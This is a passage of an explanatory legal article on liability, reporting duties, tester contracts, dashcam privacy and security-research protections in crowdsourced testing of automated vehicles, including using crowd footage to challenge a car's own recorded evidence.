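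Some defects have their own reporting rules. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of many digital products to report vulnerabilities that are being exploited. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The Act exempts cars that fall under EU vehicle-approval rules. It also counts a vulnerability as exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, so a demonstration at a contest like Pwn2Own wouldn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence for authorised companies to withhold safety information that regulators have required.

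All of this gives manufacturers a reason to act on reports, but it may also discourage them from asking for any. A company with no public reporting form has fewer embarrassing documents to disclose. It can still be liable, though, because "should have known" covers dangers that a reasonable company would have looked for, and EU liability doesn't depend on knowledge at all. The company also pays for every crash that an early report could have prevented. Nobody seems to have measured whether notice rules lead to more repairs or fewer reporting schemes.

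Some existing rules reduce the legal risk of fixing a fault. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective. The EU Product Liability Directive prevents courts from finding a product defective only because a better version came out later.

A harder question is whether a report counts as notice to the manufacturer when it goes to someone else. If D-RISK collects a story about a particular model, the manufacturer may never see it. A court would probably treat a contractor that collects reports for the manufacturer as part of the company. For an independent university database, the dispute would be over whether a reasonable manufacturer would have checked it. The argument that it would have gets stronger as more of the industry uses the database.

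### The crowd misses a fault

The manufacturer is the obvious defendant here too, and it might cite its crowdsourced testing as proof that nobody could have found the fault. The EU directive allows this *development-risk defence*, but the manufacturer has to prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The period considered covers both the launch and the time the product remained under the manufacturer's control, which could be most of the life of a car that receives over-the-air updates.

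This test concerns what people could have discovered, but a crowd's failure to report a fault shows only that its members didn't discover it. If each of 100 testers has a 1% chance of noticing a fault, there is a 37% chance that all of them will miss it, although each could have found it. A crowd using a simulator that doesn't model low sun can't discover a problem with glare, but any engineer with a camera could. The Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced accessible at the time, not the industry's usual practice. A single earlier report of the same fault could therefore defeat the defence if the manufacturer could have obtained it.

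Countries may also drop the defence. Finland will continue to do without it, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith. The presumptions that help claimants may vary too. Courts must presume a defect or its link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this easier for claimants, but it's unclear whether the directive allows that. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

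In the US, claims over defective design usually depend on whether the danger was foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided it. A manufacturer might have to explain why it didn't use crowdsourced testing. Even if hardly any of its competitors use it, that isn't a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. The claimant would still need evidence that crowdsourced testing would probably have found the fault, and so far very little research supports such a claim.

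Individual testers face little risk of liability. The EU directive makes manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses liable, but it doesn't list testers. A volunteer who overlooks a fault has normally not promised anyone that they would find it. A tester who deliberately hides a fault, perhaps to sell it to criminals, would face a much greater risk.

An organiser that vouches for a product's safety takes on more legal risk. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval the shoes carried. "Tested by 10,000 drivers" on an advert could expose a careless organiser to a similar claim.

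Suppliers of scenarios are harder to classify. The directive covers makers of defective components, which are things integrated into a product or connected to it. A scenario file that an engineer runs in a simulator never becomes part of the car. But if the manufacturer trains the driving software on scenarios with wrong speeds, and the car brakes late as a result, a claimant could argue that the data has become a component. However, the directive's introduction excludes mere information from the definition of a product. No court seems to have decided this.

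### What participants sign

A waiver gives a company little protection against claims for serious injuries. The EU directive bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. British law prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. Under the US *Restatement*, waivers don't block claims for injuries caused by new products, but some states enforce waivers for risky activities. A waiver signed by a tester has no effect on a pedestrian's claim in any of these places.

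Under an indemnity clause, a tester promises to repay the company if somebody sues it. The victim can still sue, and the promise is worth little if the tester can't pay. Its main effect may be to deter people from testing or to make them hide accidents. A fairer contract would have the company insure its testers and limit the indemnity to deliberate misconduct.

Confidentiality terms like the ones Rivian dropped can keep bystanders and other testers from hearing about a danger. US law offers rewards for revealing serious vehicle safety defects, but only to employees and contractors of manufacturers, suppliers and dealers, so an owner who tests without pay probably doesn't qualify. The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects volunteers who learn of a breach through work-related activities, but it's uncertain whether driving one's own car for a manufacturer counts as work-related.

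The contract mostly determines who owns a submitted scenario, because copyright protects how something is expressed but not the underlying facts. A driver who describes meeting a loose wheel on a hill may own the wording, but can't stop anyone from simulating a loose wheel. In the EU, a company that invests substantially in collecting or checking the contents of a database can prevent others from copying large parts of it for 15 years, so it may have stronger rights than the people who supplied the contents. Contributors who want other manufacturers to test the same danger should check that the terms let them submit it elsewhere.

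### Privacy in recorded driving

A recording of a near miss usually includes people who never agreed to take part. Gless and colleagues found that dashcam law varied widely, even between neighbouring countries. In the UK, drivers could use dashcams and courts generally accepted the footage. Germany allowed the cameras but not the recording of faces or number plates, while Austria treated windscreen cameras as illegal.

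The Court of Justice ruled in *Ryneš* (2014) that using a home camera that also films a public street isn't a purely private activity, so data protection law applies. The same reasoning could make a motorist who sends clips to a testing project responsible for the personal data in them, and the project will be responsible for whatever it stores.

Projects can avoid much of the privacy problem by extracting the positions and speeds of road users and then deleting the video. However, the EU directive gives injured people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, generally within ten years of the product's launch. Deleting footage after a month may therefore destroy the only proof of what happened. A project could instead keep blurred copies of most clips and save the originals only when someone was hurt or a claim seems likely.

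### Legal protection for security researchers

People who break into a car's software to find faults may be committing a crime if they don't have permission. In 2015, two researchers remotely slowed a Jeep to a crawl on an American motorway while a journalist who had agreed to take part was driving it. The stunt led the manufacturer to recall 1.4 million vehicles for repair, but it also endangered other drivers, who hadn't agreed to take part.

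US copyright law generally forbids bypassing software locks. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress renewed an exemption for good-faith security research for three years. It covers devices that researchers have acquired lawfully or may use with the owner's permission. Researchers must also work in an environment designed to avoid harm, so a test on a busy motorway probably wouldn't qualify. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main computer crime law. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. Britain passed its Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without any defence for good-faith research.

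A manufacturer can fill part of this gap by publishing a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. The promise should cover its suppliers too, since the entertainment unit or charger a researcher breaks into often contains another company's software.

### Using crowd data to check a car's own evidence

A car's records can be used in court as evidence against its driver. Gless and colleagues describe a Swiss driver who hit a motor scooter in 2015 and seriously injured its rider. The prosecutor relied on evidence that the car's drowsiness detector had issued several alerts and that its lane-keeping assistant had switched itself on. The driver accepted a penalty without a trial and later blamed undiagnosed sleep apnoea.

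Such evidence is hard to challenge. A drowsiness detector may combine steering, eyelid movements and sitting position in a way that no expert can fully explain, and it may misread people who weren't well represented in its training data, such as older women with drooping eyelids. The standard crash recorder in American cars stores only a few seconds before an impact and doesn't record warnings from driving assistants. Manufacturers largely decide what else a car stores, and they have an interest in blaming the driver because they may otherwise face a claim themselves.

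Gless and colleagues propose collecting evidence from the public. A network of defence lawyers could run a website where people upload dashcam clips, photographs and security footage of a crash. Connected cars nearby might also have received messages with the crashed car's position, speed and acceleration, from which an expert could reconstruct its path. Evidence that the car was driving steadily in its lane would cast doubt on the drowsiness alert, while evidence that it was weaving would help the prosecution.

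Independent checks on machines have legal precedents. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 on defendants' access to the measurement data behind a speeding charge, and Swiss law requires a second way of checking a speed measurement. Crowd data has weaknesses that a calibrated radar gun doesn't. Contributors can fake it, as students did when they fed the navigation app Waze a false traffic jam, and clips can reveal the movements of people uninvolved in the crash. To make tampering detectable, Gless and colleagues suggest recording each step in the handling of the data on a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter afterwards. A blockchain can't show that a clip was genuine when uploaded, so a court would still need to compare the clip with other recordings from the scene.
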